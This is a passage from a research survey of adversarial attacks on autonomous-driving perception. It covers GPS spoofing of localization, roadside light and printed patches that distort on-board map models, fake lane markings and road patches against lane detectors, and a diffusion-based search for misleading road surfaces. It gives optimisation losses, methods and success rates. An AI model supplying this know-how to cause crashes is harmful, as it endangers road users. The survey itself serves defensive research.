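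With two minutes to attack and the best settings for each drive, success rates were at least 97% for leaving the road and 91.3% for entering the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took less than 35 seconds on average. The attack needed both stages to succeed this often. On the Baidu drive, the constant offset alone reached the off-road threshold in 14.1% of attempts and the growing offset alone in 10.1%, compared with 98.0% for the two together.

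These figures assume the attacker knows the best settings, which differed from drive to drive. With settings chosen in advance, after up to half a day of preparation, success rates averaged 84.2% and 80.7%. The first author wrote on the technology site Synced (2021) that the team had informed 29 companies that develop or test autonomous vehicles. Seventeen had started investigating, and one had started work on a fix.

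Later experiments reproduced the attack on real vehicles. In the 2023 study *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, the attack drove a car-sized test chassis out of its lane, and the team had to stop it by hand. The team also found that the attacker can't choose where the error will grow. Only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts (0.8%) reached their goal where the road had no lane markings, so the team proposes lane detection as a check on the car's position.

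Studies disagree about the role of the car's motion. Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the IMU readings and the take-over effect. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ghost Navigator*, found that the filter gives GPS more weight as the car accelerates, and that the same false signal causes a larger error at higher speed. They therefore start the attack when the car is accelerating or cruising fast, instead of waiting for it to drift.

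In *The Ghost Navigator*'s comparison on Baidu data, FusionRipper's success rates were 59.5% for leaving the road and 45.5% for entering the oncoming lane, against 82% and 73.5% for the new attack. The comparison added three times the expected spoofing error, and its error model also allowed for the attacker's reaction time. These harsher conditions probably account for much of the drop from FusionRipper's 2020 results, since Shen and colleagues found that ordinary inaccuracies changed the success rates by less than 4%. *The Ghost Navigator* also describes tests in which a real vehicle running Baidu's software hit obstacles on either side of the road, but at only 1 to 4 m/s.

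An attacker could also target the lidar, which normally corrects false GPS readings. Nagata and colleagues designed an attack that misleads lidar-based localization with false laser returns.

Most of the success rates above describe the estimated position, not the movement of a real car. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, emphasizes that a sensor error matters only if it persists after the system combines its sensor data and through the later stages of driving. The review excludes end-to-end models. Position errors cannot misplace stored lanes in a model that uses no stored map.

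### One false lane or a misplaced map

Tampering with a stored map can change a single lane and leave everything around it correct, as in the Autoware test. The false lane may then not line up with its neighbours, so a careful attacker has to adjust the joins. A position error leaves every join intact because it moves all the stored layers together, including lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop lines. It doesn't move the vehicles that the car detects with its own sensors, so on a busy road a row of cars would all appear to be driving off-centre by the same distance.

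Position errors and tampering with the stored lanes also move any route that the software draws along those lanes. This could matter for a policy like Roach, which probably relies more on the route than on the road edges.

The two attacks also differ in when and where they take effect. A false lane in a map file causes the same error every time a car with that file passes, until someone corrects it. GPS spoofing affects only cars within range of the transmitter, and the error grows only when the filter is vulnerable. An attacker who wants cars to leave the road at a particular bend would therefore have more control by changing the map. A digital signature could expose a map file that someone altered after its release, but it can't reveal an error in the car's position.

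## Roadside light and patches that distort the map built on board

An attacker can interfere with the cameras of a car that builds its map on board, even though there is no stored map to alter or misplace. Light from the roadside, or a printed pattern on a board, can hide or distort part of the scene. The map model fills in the missing part from boundaries that are still visible, so it often draws a clean boundary in the wrong place rather than a gap or a ragged line. Because the error is partly predictable, an attacker can aim for a specific wrong road.

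### Symmetry bias

When a side road branches off to the right of a straight road, the left edge of the main road continues straight while the right edge bends into the side road. If glare covers the bend, MapTR can still use the left edge and the part of the right edge before the bend, both of which are straight. The model may therefore draw the right edge straight past the junction, omitting the side road from the map.

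Lou and colleagues call this tendency symmetry bias. In a symmetric scene, such as a straight road or a crossroads, the two edges have similar or mirrored shapes. In an asymmetric scene, such as a fork or a merge, one edge turns away while the other stays fairly straight. The team sorted nuScenes frames by comparing the curvature of the two edges, then used GPT-4o, a model that processes images and text, to remove frames wrongly marked as asymmetric. They ran two map models on 100 scenes of each kind without interference and sorted the predicted maps by the same method.

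| Model | Real scene | Predicted symmetric | Predicted asymmetric | No boundary predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | Symmetric | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| MapTR | Asymmetric | 31 | 69 | 0 |
| VectorMapNet | Symmetric | 89 | 7 | 4 |
| VectorMapNet | Asymmetric | 60 | 32 | 8 |

MapTR drew 31 of the asymmetric scenes as symmetric, and VectorMapNet drew 60. Lou and colleagues give 35 for MapTR in their text, but the row adds up to 100 only with 31. MapTR made the opposite error in 19 symmetric scenes, so its counts show only a modest bias, and part of the difference could be chance. The bias is much clearer for VectorMapNet, which made the opposite error in only 7 scenes. Some of the maps counted as symmetric may also show a turn, but one drawn too gently to meet the curvature threshold used to sort them.

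The team got better evidence about MapTR from another experiment, which used light and patches to try to make it map asymmetric roads as symmetric and symmetric roads as asymmetric. In asymmetric scenes, the AP for road boundaries fell from 48.9% to 40.8% with light and to 39.2% with a patch. In symmetric scenes, it fell only from 60.4% to 59.2% with light and to 59.1% with a patch. MapTR was therefore much easier to push towards a symmetric road than away from one. Symmetric scenes can still be attacked, since an attack that simply maximized the boundary error lowered their AP by 6 to 8 points.

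Lou and colleagues propose three causes:

- **Training data.** Only 2,471 of 10,305 training frames (24%) were asymmetric.
- **Network design.** Because MapTR's candidates exchange information, a straight edge can influence the prediction of a bending one.
- **Map format.** Each element consists of 20 points with no constraint on their overall shape, so a curve can easily turn into a straight line.

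The first cause has the most support because further training on asymmetric scenes weakened most of the attacks. The team didn't change the network or the map format to test the other two.

They also measured MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and comparing the outputs. The uncertainty was 0.178 where MapTR wrongly drew a symmetric road, but 0.464 where it drew an asymmetric one. A planner therefore can't rely on low uncertainty to mean the map is right.

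### Road straightening and early turns

Lou and colleagues used the bias for two kinds of attack. Road straightening attacks remove a turn from the map. Early turn attacks shift the edge of a turn outwards, so the side road appears to begin before it does. Each attack has its own loss function, and a lower loss means a better result for the attacker.

For road straightening, the loss is the Chamfer distance between the predicted boundary and a false one that runs parallel to the opposite edge instead of turning. If the left edge is straight and the real right edge has the points (4, 0), (4, 10), (4, 20) and (9, 30), in metres to the right of the car and ahead of it, the false boundary ends at (4, 30) instead of (9, 30). If the model predicts the real edge, three of the four points match and the fourth is 5 m off, measured from either boundary to the other, so the loss is the average, 1.25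 m. If the predicted edge ends at (6, 30), the loss is 0.5 m, and if it runs straight, the loss is zero.

The early-turn attack has no fixed target shape. Its loss only measures how far the boundary has moved away from the lane. Let bᵢ be a point on the real boundary, cᵢ the matching point on the centreline of the adjacent lane, and b̂ᵢ the matching point on the predicted boundary. The outward direction at that point is

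dᵢ = (bᵢ − cᵢ) / ‖bᵢ − cᵢ‖

and the outward shift is

Δᵢ = (b̂ᵢ − bᵢ) · dᵢ.

In the form that Hu and colleagues give, the loss is the average over all points of

−α · max(Δᵢ, 0) + β · max(−Δᵢ, 0).

The first term, weighted by α, rewards a shift towards the roadside, and the second, weighted by β, penalizes a shift into the road. When both weights are 1, the loss is the negative of the average outward shift. If three points move 1.0 m outwards, 0.6 m outwards and 0.1 m inwards, the loss is (−1.0 − 0.6 + 0.1) / 3 = −0.5 m. A larger β steers the search away from interference that pushes part of the boundary into the road.

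The straightening loss reaches zero when the false road is complete. But the early-turn loss keeps falling as the boundary moves further out, so the attacker controls the direction of an early-turn error better than its size.

An early turn is also harder to produce than a straightened road, because the edge that suggests the false shape lies beyond the turn, where it is further away and gives the model weaker visual evidence. In road straightening, the opposite edge suggests the false shape, and it runs right beside the car.

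### Results on recorded scenes

To test the two attacks, Lou and colleagues added simulated glare or a simulated patch to the camera images of 100 asymmetric nuScenes frames. They then used Hybrid A* to plan paths on the maps that MapTR generated from these images.

The team compared their method with two general-purpose searches that had the same limit of 400 queries but no information about where the road was asymmetric. A random search tried many roadside positions and kept the one that best achieved the attacker's objective. Particle-swarm optimization repeatedly moved its candidate positions towards the best ones found so far. For the patch, both searches could also optimize the printed pattern. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for light and the second is for a patch.

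| Search method | Boundary AP, straightening | Scenes with an unreachable goal | Boundary AP, early turn | Scenes with an unsafe path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 48.9% | 27% | 48.9% | 10% |
| Random search | 43.3% / 44.7% | 34% / 33% | 47.3% / 46.6% | 22% / 11% |
| Particle swarm | 42.4% / 44.8% | 37% / 34% | 45.9% / 46.8% | 21% / 14% |
| Lou and colleagues | 39.9% / 39.0% | 44% / 44% | 46.2% / 44.2% | 27% / 21% |

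Straightening with a patch lowered boundary AP the most, from 48.9% to 39.0%. Light lowered boundary AP slightly less but lowered lane-divider AP more, from 54.2% to 44.4%, while a patch lowered it only to 49.0%. Glare probably spreads over more of the image than a patch covers, and so affects more parts of the map.

The attacks raised the rate of unsafe trajectories from 10% to 27%, an increase of 17 percentage points, though Lou and colleagues write in their abstract that the rate increases "by up to 27%". They also write there that the attacks make up to 44% of targeted routes unreachable, but 27% of the scenes had an unreachable goal without any attack, so that increase is also 17 points.

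The random search already caused much of this damage. With light, it made 12 more scenes unsafe, compared with 17 for the specialized method, so knowing the symmetry bias added only five scenes out of 100. This knowledge helped more with the other two attacks. For the early-turn patch, random search added one unsafe scene and the specialized method added 11. For straightening, random search added six or seven unreachable scenes and the specialized method added 17.

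The "random" search kept the best of many positions, so its result doesn't show that a single lamp in an arbitrary place would do as much harm. The study doesn't report a rate for one arbitrary position, which would be a better comparison for accidental glare.

The early-turn results also vary slightly within the study. When Lou and colleagues compare MapTR with other models, they report that 26% of scenes are unsafe with light and 17% with a patch, instead of 27% and 21%. With the lower figures, the patch adds only seven unsafe scenes.

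### Test scenes and single frames

Lou and colleagues drew the 100 test scenes at random from 407 asymmetric frames, which made up 19% of the 2,095 validation frames with usable boundaries. This choice suits a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose a fork or a merge, but it gives little information about the risk on an average stretch of road. When the team tried to flip the scene type in randomly chosen frames, boundary AP fell by 2.9 points with light and 4.9 with a patch, compared with 8.1 and 9.7 in asymmetric scenes.

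The scenes may not all be independent either. nuScenes has two annotated frames per second, so several of the 407 frames could show the same junction from slightly different positions. The results would then cover fewer than 100 different places.

MapTR had probably seen many of these places during training. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that 79.4% of nuScenes validation frames lie within 5 m of a training frame. In one example, MapTR drew a side branch that no camera could see, apparently from memory. After training on a split with separate training and test locations, MapTR missed the branch, and its boundary AP on the validation set was 26.7% instead of 52.6%.

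*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) describes a similar case with SparseDrive, an end-to-end driving model. On a street in Singapore, a version trained at that location drew a drop-off zone before it was visible to the cameras, while a version not trained there drew only a straight road.

They also compared visible and hidden parts of the road in two other models, scoring each by the overlap between the predicted and real road areas divided by the total area that either covers. DiffusionDrive scored 0.66 on visible ground and 0.65 on hidden ground when the training data included nearby places, but 0.54 and 0.48 when it did not. Its accuracy on hidden road thus depended heavily on having training data from nearby.

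Memory of roads seen in training might help a model map a turn that glare has hidden, so the attacks could succeed more often on unfamiliar roads. But the model would also miss more turns on those roads without any attack, leaving fewer for the attacker to remove. Neither Lou and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested their attacks in places separate from those used for training.

Planning on single frames also leaves out how the map changes as the car approaches the turn. If a side road disappears from one map and returns in the next, the car may only slow briefly, but if the road stays hidden until the car has passed, the car misses the turn.

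Even without an attack, the planner failed to reach at least one goal in 27% of the scenes. A car that relied on this combination of map model and planner would often get stuck at forks, so a usable system would need some way to correct or work around bad maps. Combining maps over time might do this and could also weaken the attack, or it might preserve a false edge after the interference has ended. The experiments couldn't test which would happen, because MapTR drew each map from a single set of images.

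### Other map models

An attacker may not know which map model a car uses, so Lou and colleagues prepared the interference with MapTR and tested it on VectorMapNet. The straightening attack still worked, raising the share of scenes with an unreachable goal from 58% to 66% with light and 73% with a patch. The early-turn attack did not transfer. The share of scenes with an unsafe path was 25% without interference, 25% with light and 24% with a patch.

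The team also attacked two newer models, MapQR and GeMap. Both predict boundaries more accurately than MapTR in undisturbed scenes, but their greater accuracy gave them little protection.

| Model | Scenes with an unreachable goal: before → light / patch | Scenes with an unsafe path: before → light / patch |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27% → 44% / 44% | 10% → 26% / 17% |
| MapQR | 17% → 30% / 26% | 18% → 31% / 29% |
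| GeMap | 19% → 36% / 39% | 10% → 26% / 21% |

The third proposed cause of symmetry bias is the unconstrained map format. GeMap represents the geometry of map elements explicitly, yet its share of unreachable scenes rose at least as much as MapTR's, so a better representation of shape may not be enough on its own. The attacks also affected a version of GeMap with lidar, though less, and they disrupted both the map and the planned path of the end-to-end model VAD.

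Another group, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), tested the patch for a different purpose in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*. It failed to make MapTR draw false boundaries at chosen positions, and two automated judges rated the patched images as realistic at most 9% of the time. These results don't contradict the earlier ones, because straightening an existing boundary is a different task from creating a new one, but they suggest that the patch depends on a nearby boundary that already supports the false shape.

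### Tests with a real car

Lou and colleagues also tested the attacks on closed roads in an industrial park, using a car with six cameras and the same MapTR model. They first compared a light at a random roadside position with one at a position chosen by their method, in one symmetric and one asymmetric scene. In the asymmetric scene, the randomly placed light slightly distorted the map but left the turn in place, while the light at the chosen position made the map show a straight road. Neither position changed the map of the symmetric scene.

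They then tested eight asymmetric scenes, although the introduction to their study mentions only five.

| Objective | No interference | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road straightening | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Early turn | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

MapTR had already drawn one of the eight scenes as straight without interference, so the light changed the result in seven. Lou and colleagues also defined success generously for early turns. In one of the three successes with light, the attack deleted the right-hand boundary from the map instead of moving it, but they counted this as an early turn because a car could still hit the kerb.

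These tests partly address the concern about familiar places. The industrial park was probably not in MapTR's training data, yet MapTR drew seven of the eight turns correctly without interference and failed to draw those seven correctly with it. The success of road straightening therefore doesn't seem to depend on scenes from the training area.

Ambient lighting affected the patch more than it affected the roadside light. In two cloudy scenes, both methods straightened the road in the map each time, but only the light produced an early turn, and only once. At night, the patch was almost invisible to the cameras and had no effect, while the light could still straighten the road.

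In another test, a passing vehicle blocked the cameras' view of the turn, so the map showed a straight road. The same error can occur in ordinary traffic without an attacker. Because a passing vehicle has no specially designed pattern, this result also supports the explanation that the model fills in a hidden turn from the visible edges.

The tests show that the attacks can change a map made from real camera images. For each scene, the team recorded images at one chosen location with and without interference and ran the map model on them. The resulting maps did not steer the car, so the tests don't show that the attacks can change how a car drives. The team also didn't test any commercial system. They argue that such systems would be vulnerable because symmetric roads dominate real-world driving data and planners rarely check their maps thoroughly, but they didn't measure either point for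 a commercial car.

### Why one light often fails

An attack with a single light can fail because the map model reconstructs the turn from another edge that is still visible. Hu and colleagues, several of whom worked on the 2025 study, call this cross-boundary compensation. It results from the same exchange of information that causes symmetry bias, but here the exchange helps the model map the turn correctly.

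The attacker can't solve this problem by searching for a better position if the two edges are too far apart for one light to cover both. Hu and colleagues therefore assign three roles to the boundaries in a scene. The target boundary is the one the attacker wants to change. A guiding boundary supports the false shape and should stay visible. A compensation boundary supports the real shape, so the attacker needs to disturb it too.

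The roles depend on the objective. On the straight road with a side road to the right, for example, the target is the road's right edge, which bends into the side road.

| Boundary | Road straightening | Early turn |
|---|---|---|
| Edge that bends into the side road | Target | Target |
| Straight edge on the opposite side | Guiding | Compensation |
| Other edge of the side road | Compensation | Guiding |

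A road edge that helps the road-straightening attack hinders the early-turn attack, and vice versa. The straight edge opposite the side road makes the road look straight, but it also helps the model place the turn correctly. The far edge of the side road shows that a turn exists, but it also makes an earlier bend plausible.

TwinIR, the near-infrared attack by Hu and colleagues, first finds the best single spot to disturb on the target boundary. It then adds a second spot on the compensation boundary if this lowers the loss further. They tested it on the same 100 nuScenes frames, with MapTR and two newer models, MGMap and DAMap.

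| Model | Scenes with an unreachable goal: none / one spot / two spots | Scenes with an unsafe path: none / one spot / two spots |
|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 27% / 44% / 55% | 10% / 27% / 30% |
| MGMap | 26% / 40% / 51% | 13% / 26% / 32% |
| DAMap | 26% / 41% / 53% | 14% / 25% / 33% |
| Average | 26.33% / 41.67% / 53.00% | 12.33% / 26.00% / 31.67% |

On average, the second spot added 11.33 percentage points to the share of scenes with an unreachable goal and 5.67 points to the share with an unsafe path. The gain for straightening was similar in all three models. For early turns, it ranged from eight scenes with DAMap to three with MapTR, which is too few to conclude much about MapTR alone.

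Using more than two spots made little further difference. In MapTR's straightening results, mAP fell from 47.10% without interference to 40.11% with one spot, 38.14% with two and 37.54% with five. Hu and colleagues interpret this as evidence for compensation, because once the attack has disturbed both the target and the compensation boundary, little useful information is left to remove. The pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that each additional light does less damage wherever it falls.

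The study only compares two lights with one light and with no interference, so it shows that two lights do more damage than one, but not how much of the extra damage depends on choosing the right boundary. A better test would compare a second light on the compensation boundary with a second light somewhere else. The study doesn't include this comparison or any random baseline.

Some of the two-spot attack's gain could also come from extra search. Hu and colleagues say that all methods had the same query budget, but their implementation details describe up to 400 candidates for the first spot and another 400 for the second. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the early-turn map scores differ between two parts of the study. For MGMap, the second spot lowers mAP by 2.03 points in the main results but by 3.62 in the test with different numbers of lights.

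Hu and colleagues also tried TwinIR on a real car in a closed test field. They kept the car stationary, recorded its camera images, and ran the map model on them afterwards. Their examples show a straighter road and an earlier turn, as intended. However, they report no success rate or planning results for these tests, so the evidence is weaker than that from the eight-scene trial from 2025.

To show that the light was hard to notice, the researchers compared a phone photograph with an image from an infrared camera, but they did not test whether passers-by or drivers would see it. The car's cameras had no filter blocking infrared light. Cameras with one would record much less of the interference, so TwinIR might have little effect on them.

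## Road-surface changes that create or hide lanes and boundaries

An attacker can also change the look of the road itself with stickers, a patch on the asphalt or a shadow. Researchers first studied such changes on lane detectors, the models that driver-assistance systems use to find lane lines in front-camera images. A lane detector outputs less than a full BEV map, usually just the lines of the car's own lane and its neighbours. But the car relies on it in the same way, steering along the middle of whatever lane the detector outputs.

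### Altered lane markings on a Tesla

Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Model S running software from 2018. The team reverse engineered the software and found that Autopilot added detected lanes to a local virtual map, in which its controller located the car before choosing how to steer. Fake markings on the road could therefore add a lane to the map that didn't exist.

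The team first tried to hide a lane line. Strong digital noise around the line in a camera image made the detector miss it, but weaker noise barely changed the output. Patches on a real road also made the line disappear from the car's display, though the team thought that even the smallest effective change would alert a driver. They concluded that lane lines were hard to hide from the detector, and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken and partly covered lines.

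A detector that can complete a broken line from a few fragments might also complete a line that doesn't exist, and creating a false lane proved easier. The team put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, where the car had no continuous lines to follow. With automatic steering on, the car treated the stickers as a continuation of its lane and drove into the oncoming lane. The team described this as a demonstration and didn't report how many attempts they made.

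In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with a summary of the work, Tesla called the result "not a real-world concern" because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should be ready to do so. This reasoning holds only if the driver is attentive and has enough time to react, and it doesn't apply to driverless cars.

### A road patch optimized from above

In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) objected that the stickers had worked only where there were no lane lines, conditions that lane-centring systems are not designed for. They set out to push a car out of a marked lane before its driver could react. They targeted OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that detects the lane lines, plans a path midway between them and steers along it. Their attack, Dirty Road Patch, uses a printed patch that looks like a dirty road repair. (Takami Sato,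 the first author, is not the Miyu Sato of the map-tampering tests in Autoware.)

Fooling the detector in one image barely moves the car. In the cars studied, the steering angle could change by at most 0.25° every 10 ms. A false lane in one frame could therefore turn the steering by only 1.25° before the next frame arrived, which moves a car at 72 km/h sideways by at most 0.3 mm. The patch has to mislead the detector in many frames in a row, but each success moves the car and changes the camera's view of the road and the patch. If the patch were designed only for the views in a recording, the camera would soon see it from positions the recording doesn't cover.

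Sato and colleagues solved this by simulating the drive in a top-down view. They took a recording of an ordinary drive along the target road and projected each camera frame onto the ground plane. In this view the patch is the same size in every frame, and moving the car sideways only slides the image. If the car is 0.2 m further left than in the recording, the road image slides 0.2 m to the right.

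Let Vₜ be the top-down version of frame t, P the patch, and Sₜ the car's state under attack, meaning its position, heading and speed. The simulation repeats two steps:

Xₜ = camera view of (Vₜ with P added, moved to match Sₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = M(Sₜ, steering that OpenPilot chooses for Xₜ)

M is a simple model of how a car moves when it steers. The first step produces the image the camera would see, and the second calculates where the car would go next. The team could therefore track a patch's effect through a whole drive without a real car or a 3D model of the road.

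The researchers optimized the patch to increase the slope of the planned path, summed over all frames and all points along the path. They used this sum instead of the steering angle because gradients can't pass through some steps in the steering controller. A larger sum means the path bends more sharply to one side, and the controller follows that path. The software calculates how the patch area in each frame should change to increase the sum, projects those changes back into the top-down view, and averages them into one update for the whole patch. The researchers also kept the patch grey, kept its marks darker than the lane lines, and redrew any real lane lines it covered.

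The main test used 40 ten-second clips from recorded drives, half on highways and half on local roads. The team tested one attack to the left and one to the right in each clip, for a total of 80 scenarios. An attack succeeded if the car moved sideways by more than 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road within 2.5 seconds, the reaction time the team assumed for drivers. At the least visible of three settings, the attack succeeded in 97.5% of scenarios, after an average of 0.903 seconds. At the other two settings, it succeeded in all scenarios, after averages of 0.887 and 0.886 seconds.

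These distances bring a car from the middle of its lane to the lane line. They are much smaller than those Shen and colleagues required for leaving the pavement, so the two sets of success rates aren't comparable. The team also simulated the drives with the same method it had used to produce the patches, which could favour the attack. To check this, the team disturbed the car's position during the test. The success rate stayed at 95% or more even when the car was on average 1 m from the position the design assumed.

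Comparing Dirty Road Patch with two simpler attacks shows how much simulating successive frames contributed. One optimized the patch for a single frame seen from slightly different positions, and the other drew a straight white line in the same area. With the longest patch area, Dirty Road Patch succeeded in 100% of scenarios, the single-frame version in 50% and the drawn line in 53.75%. With the shortest, the rates were 66.25%, 0% and 2.5%. A short false line had been enough at Tencent's unmarked intersection, but it rarely succeeded on a road where real lines remained visible.

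### Evidence from whole vehicles

Sato and colleagues never laid a patch on a real road in front of a moving car. They tested the steps from patch to collision separately:

- **From print to steering.** They printed a road and a patch at 1:12 scale and filmed them with OpenPilot's own camera. The software chose a steering angle of 24.5° to the left, close to the 23.4° that the design predicted. Without the patch it steered 0.9° to the right.
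- **From patch to collision, in simulation.** In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions.
- **From false lane to collision, in a real car.** They fed a false lane directly into the software of a Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 attempts, and in none of 10 attempts without the attack.

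In the Camry test, the car's other safety functions also helped little. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lane. Automatic emergency braking never activated, and the forward collision warning sounded in only five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. The results support each step of the attack, but they don't establish how often the whole attack would succeed on a public road.

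Sato and Chen (2021) later questioned whether the usual scores for lane detectors predict such outcomes. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, they attacked four kinds of lane detector with patches and drawn lines. A white-box patch reduced accuracy from 72–94% to 36–58%. But when they connected the detectors to OpenPilot's steering in simulation, the detector that was most robust by the usual scores was the least robust in driving.

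Such a reversal is possible because the standard accuracy score counts a point as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the real line, wherever it is. As Sato and Chen point out, an error close to the car affects steering more than a distant one, and a detector that mistakes the next lane's left line for the car's own can pull the car far to the left. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (2022) proposes measuring the result directly, as the car's largest distance from the lane centre while the detector is steering it:

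E = max |Lₜ − Cₜ|, over all times t,

where Lₜ is the car's sideways position and Cₜ that of the lane centre. Unlike accuracy on separate images, this is a closed-loop measure.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) later tested the full chain with a real car. The attack used stripes of sunlight inside a larger shadow, because lane detectors can mistake such stripes for painted lines. In simulation, OpenPilot detected a single false stripe as a line, but the car stayed in its lane because the software soon returned to following the real markings or the kerb. The attack needed a second stripe to form a complete false lane. Hu and colleagues added a second roadside lamp for a similar reason.

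In the road test, the team drove a Honda Civic running OpenPilot along a mock lane in a controlled area. The software accepted first one stripe and then the other, and steered the car out of the lane into cardboard barriers. This shows that a pattern on real ground can change a real car's path through its camera, detector and steering. But the mock lane was only 1.6 m wide, less than half the width of a highway lane and narrower than most cars, so the software may have had weaker evidence for the real lane than on a normal road. The account of the test does not include how often the car left the lane. In simulation, this off-road scenario was the least dangerous of three, with a high risk only at higher speeds.

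Sato and Chen also cite a demonstration in which lane lines projected from a drone at night misled a Tesla. Together with Tencent's stickers, this brings to three the cases in which a false lane on the ground moved a real car. All three involved driver assistance based on lane detection, and none included a measured success rate on ordinary marked roads.

### How MIRAGE searches for misleading road surfaces

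Unlike a lane detector, MapTR outputs a full BEV map, so a road-surface attack on it would falsify the map directly. Wang and colleagues (2026), who also tested the roadside patch, built MIRAGE to find such attacks automatically. It alters camera images of a real scene until MapTR makes a chosen kind of error, while trying to keep the images realistic.

MIRAGE uses MagicDrive, a diffusion model that generates images for all six cameras around a car. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. MagicDrive works on compressed codes rather than pixels. An encoder turns an image into a code, a decoder turns a code back into an image, and the set of all possible codes is called the latent space. Because the model learned from real driving images, a small change to a scene's code tends to give the same scene with different shadows or asphalt, while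 a small change to its pixels usually just adds noise.

The search combines several components, each of which prevents a particular failure.

MIRAGE encodes the six real camera images as codes z, then searches for a small change δ to those codes, with every entry of δ between −0.5 and 0.5. It starts from real images because random codes would produce a different street.

**Partial regeneration.** MIRAGE mixes the changed code with noise,

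z′ = √a · (z + δ) + √(1 − a) · ε,

where ε is random noise and a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the scene survives. The diffusion model then removes the noise in the last 6 of its usual 20 steps. With more steps, cars and buildings would start to change too, and with fewer there would be little room to alter the road surface. The noise ε stays the same throughout the search. Otherwise the images would differ from one attempt to the next for reasons unrelated to δ, and the search would have no stable target.

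A ControlNet, an additional network, feeds the true BEV map to the diffusion model during denoising, so the new images should show the same lanes and edges as the old ones. Without this constraint, the search could succeed by drawing a different road, which MapTR would then map correctly.

**Guidance towards plausible changes.** The search could still warp buildings or the sky. MIRAGE discourages this with CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space, so that software can compare a picture with a description. Let v be the direction in which the picture has changed, t the direction for a description such as a road with shadows or a wet road surface, and n the direction for distorted cars, warped buildings and unnatural skies. The guidance term is

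1 − cos(v, t) + ½ · max(0, cos(v, n)).

It is zero if the picture has changed exactly as described and not at all towards the unwanted distortions.

To remove boundaries, the search lowers MapTR's confidence in all its candidate elements and scatters their points. To inject a boundary, it picks the candidates closest to a chosen place, raises their confidence and pulls their points into a line across the road. In each of 30 rounds, the software generates the images, runs MapTR, and backpropagates through MapTR and the diffusion model to improve δ.

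Guiding the attack towards shadows or wet asphalt had little effect on suppression. MIRAGE suppressed 57.7% of boundary detections both without guidance and with guidance towards shadows, and 53.8% with guidance towards a wet road. Guidance improved injection, with MapTR detecting 1.88 more boundaries per scene without it, 2.10 more with shadows and 2.15 more with a wet road. Wang and colleagues suggest that straight shadows add lines that the map model can misidentify as road edges.

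### Effects on the map and the planned path

The team tested each objective on 100 nuScenes scenes and compared MIRAGE with two other attacks. The first changes every pixel slightly. It requires control over the camera data, so it serves as an upper bound rather than a roadside threat. The second is the team's own version of Lou and colleagues' patch. The team then ran a planner based on A*, a standard shortest-path search, on each map.

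| Objective and measure | Pixel noise | Roadside patch | MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal: change in boundary detections | −72.0% | −19.2% | −57.7% |
| Removal: corrupted path | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Removal: off-road path | 55% | 39% | 52% |
| Removal: false stop | 34% | 20% | 33% |
| Injection: change in boundary detections per scene | −1.82 | −0.06 | +1.88 |
| Injection: corrupted path | 92% | 87% | 93% |
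| Injection: off-road path | 11% | 3% | 15% |
| Injection: false stop | 25% | 5% | 33% |

In removal attacks, MIRAGE reduced the average number of detected boundaries from 8.14 to 3.44 per scene, nearly as large a reduction as pixel noise achieved. In injection attacks, it was the only method that raised the number. Pixel noise disrupts the features MapTR uses to detect lines, so it removes boundaries even when the attack is meant to add them. A diffusion model can draw a long, coherent feature, such as the edge of a shadow, that MapTR detects as a boundary. Removal put up to 52% of paths off the road and injection only 15%, although the study's introduction mentions the 52% figure together with injection.

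The path measures need care, because their names suggest more than they count.

A path counts as corrupted if its total penalty is higher on the attacked map than on the clean one, by any amount. The planner divides the ground into squares of 0.25 m and assigns a penalty of 1 to a free square, 50 to a divider and 200 to a boundary. A detour of a single square is therefore enough, which explains why the patch scored 95%, almost the same as MIRAGE's 96%, despite removing only a fifth of the detections. The 96% is also hard to interpret for a removal attack, because deleting lines from a map can't raise the lowest penalty a path can have. Either the attack also displaced lines or the team calculated the penalty in some other way. The study calls this measure the "unsafe plan trajectory rate", but Lou and colleagues' unsafe-trajectory rate counts only paths that cross a real boundary.

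The off-road rate comes closer to that meaning, though the study defines it in two ways. The main text counts paths that cross a boundary in MapTR's own map of the clean scene, while an appendix counts paths that leave the real road. The two can differ considerably because MapTR misses boundaries even in clean scenes. The study gives no off-road rate for the same scenes without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the 52% the attack caused. The rate reached 28% on unaltered scenes that the team picked for MapTR's worst errors. The patch reached 39% while suppressing a third as many detections as MIRAGE. This could mean that a few important boundaries matter more than the total number suppressed, or that the planner often left the road even without an attack.

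A false stop is a path that ends more than 5 m before its goal or strays more than 3.5 m to the side of the clean path, so some of the 33% may be swerves rather than stops. Pixel noise also caused false stops in 25% of the injection scenes, even though it reduced the number of boundaries, so MIRAGE's rate can't be due to invented boundaries alone.

The planner also limits the conclusions. In Lou and colleagues' tests, the planner treated boundaries as walls, but here the planner penalizes crossing a boundary one square thick as much as driving about 50 m on free road, so it will cross if going around adds more distance than that. The planning was also open loop. The same images shifted the paths of the end-to-end model VAD, though this tested transfer, not an attack designed for VAD.

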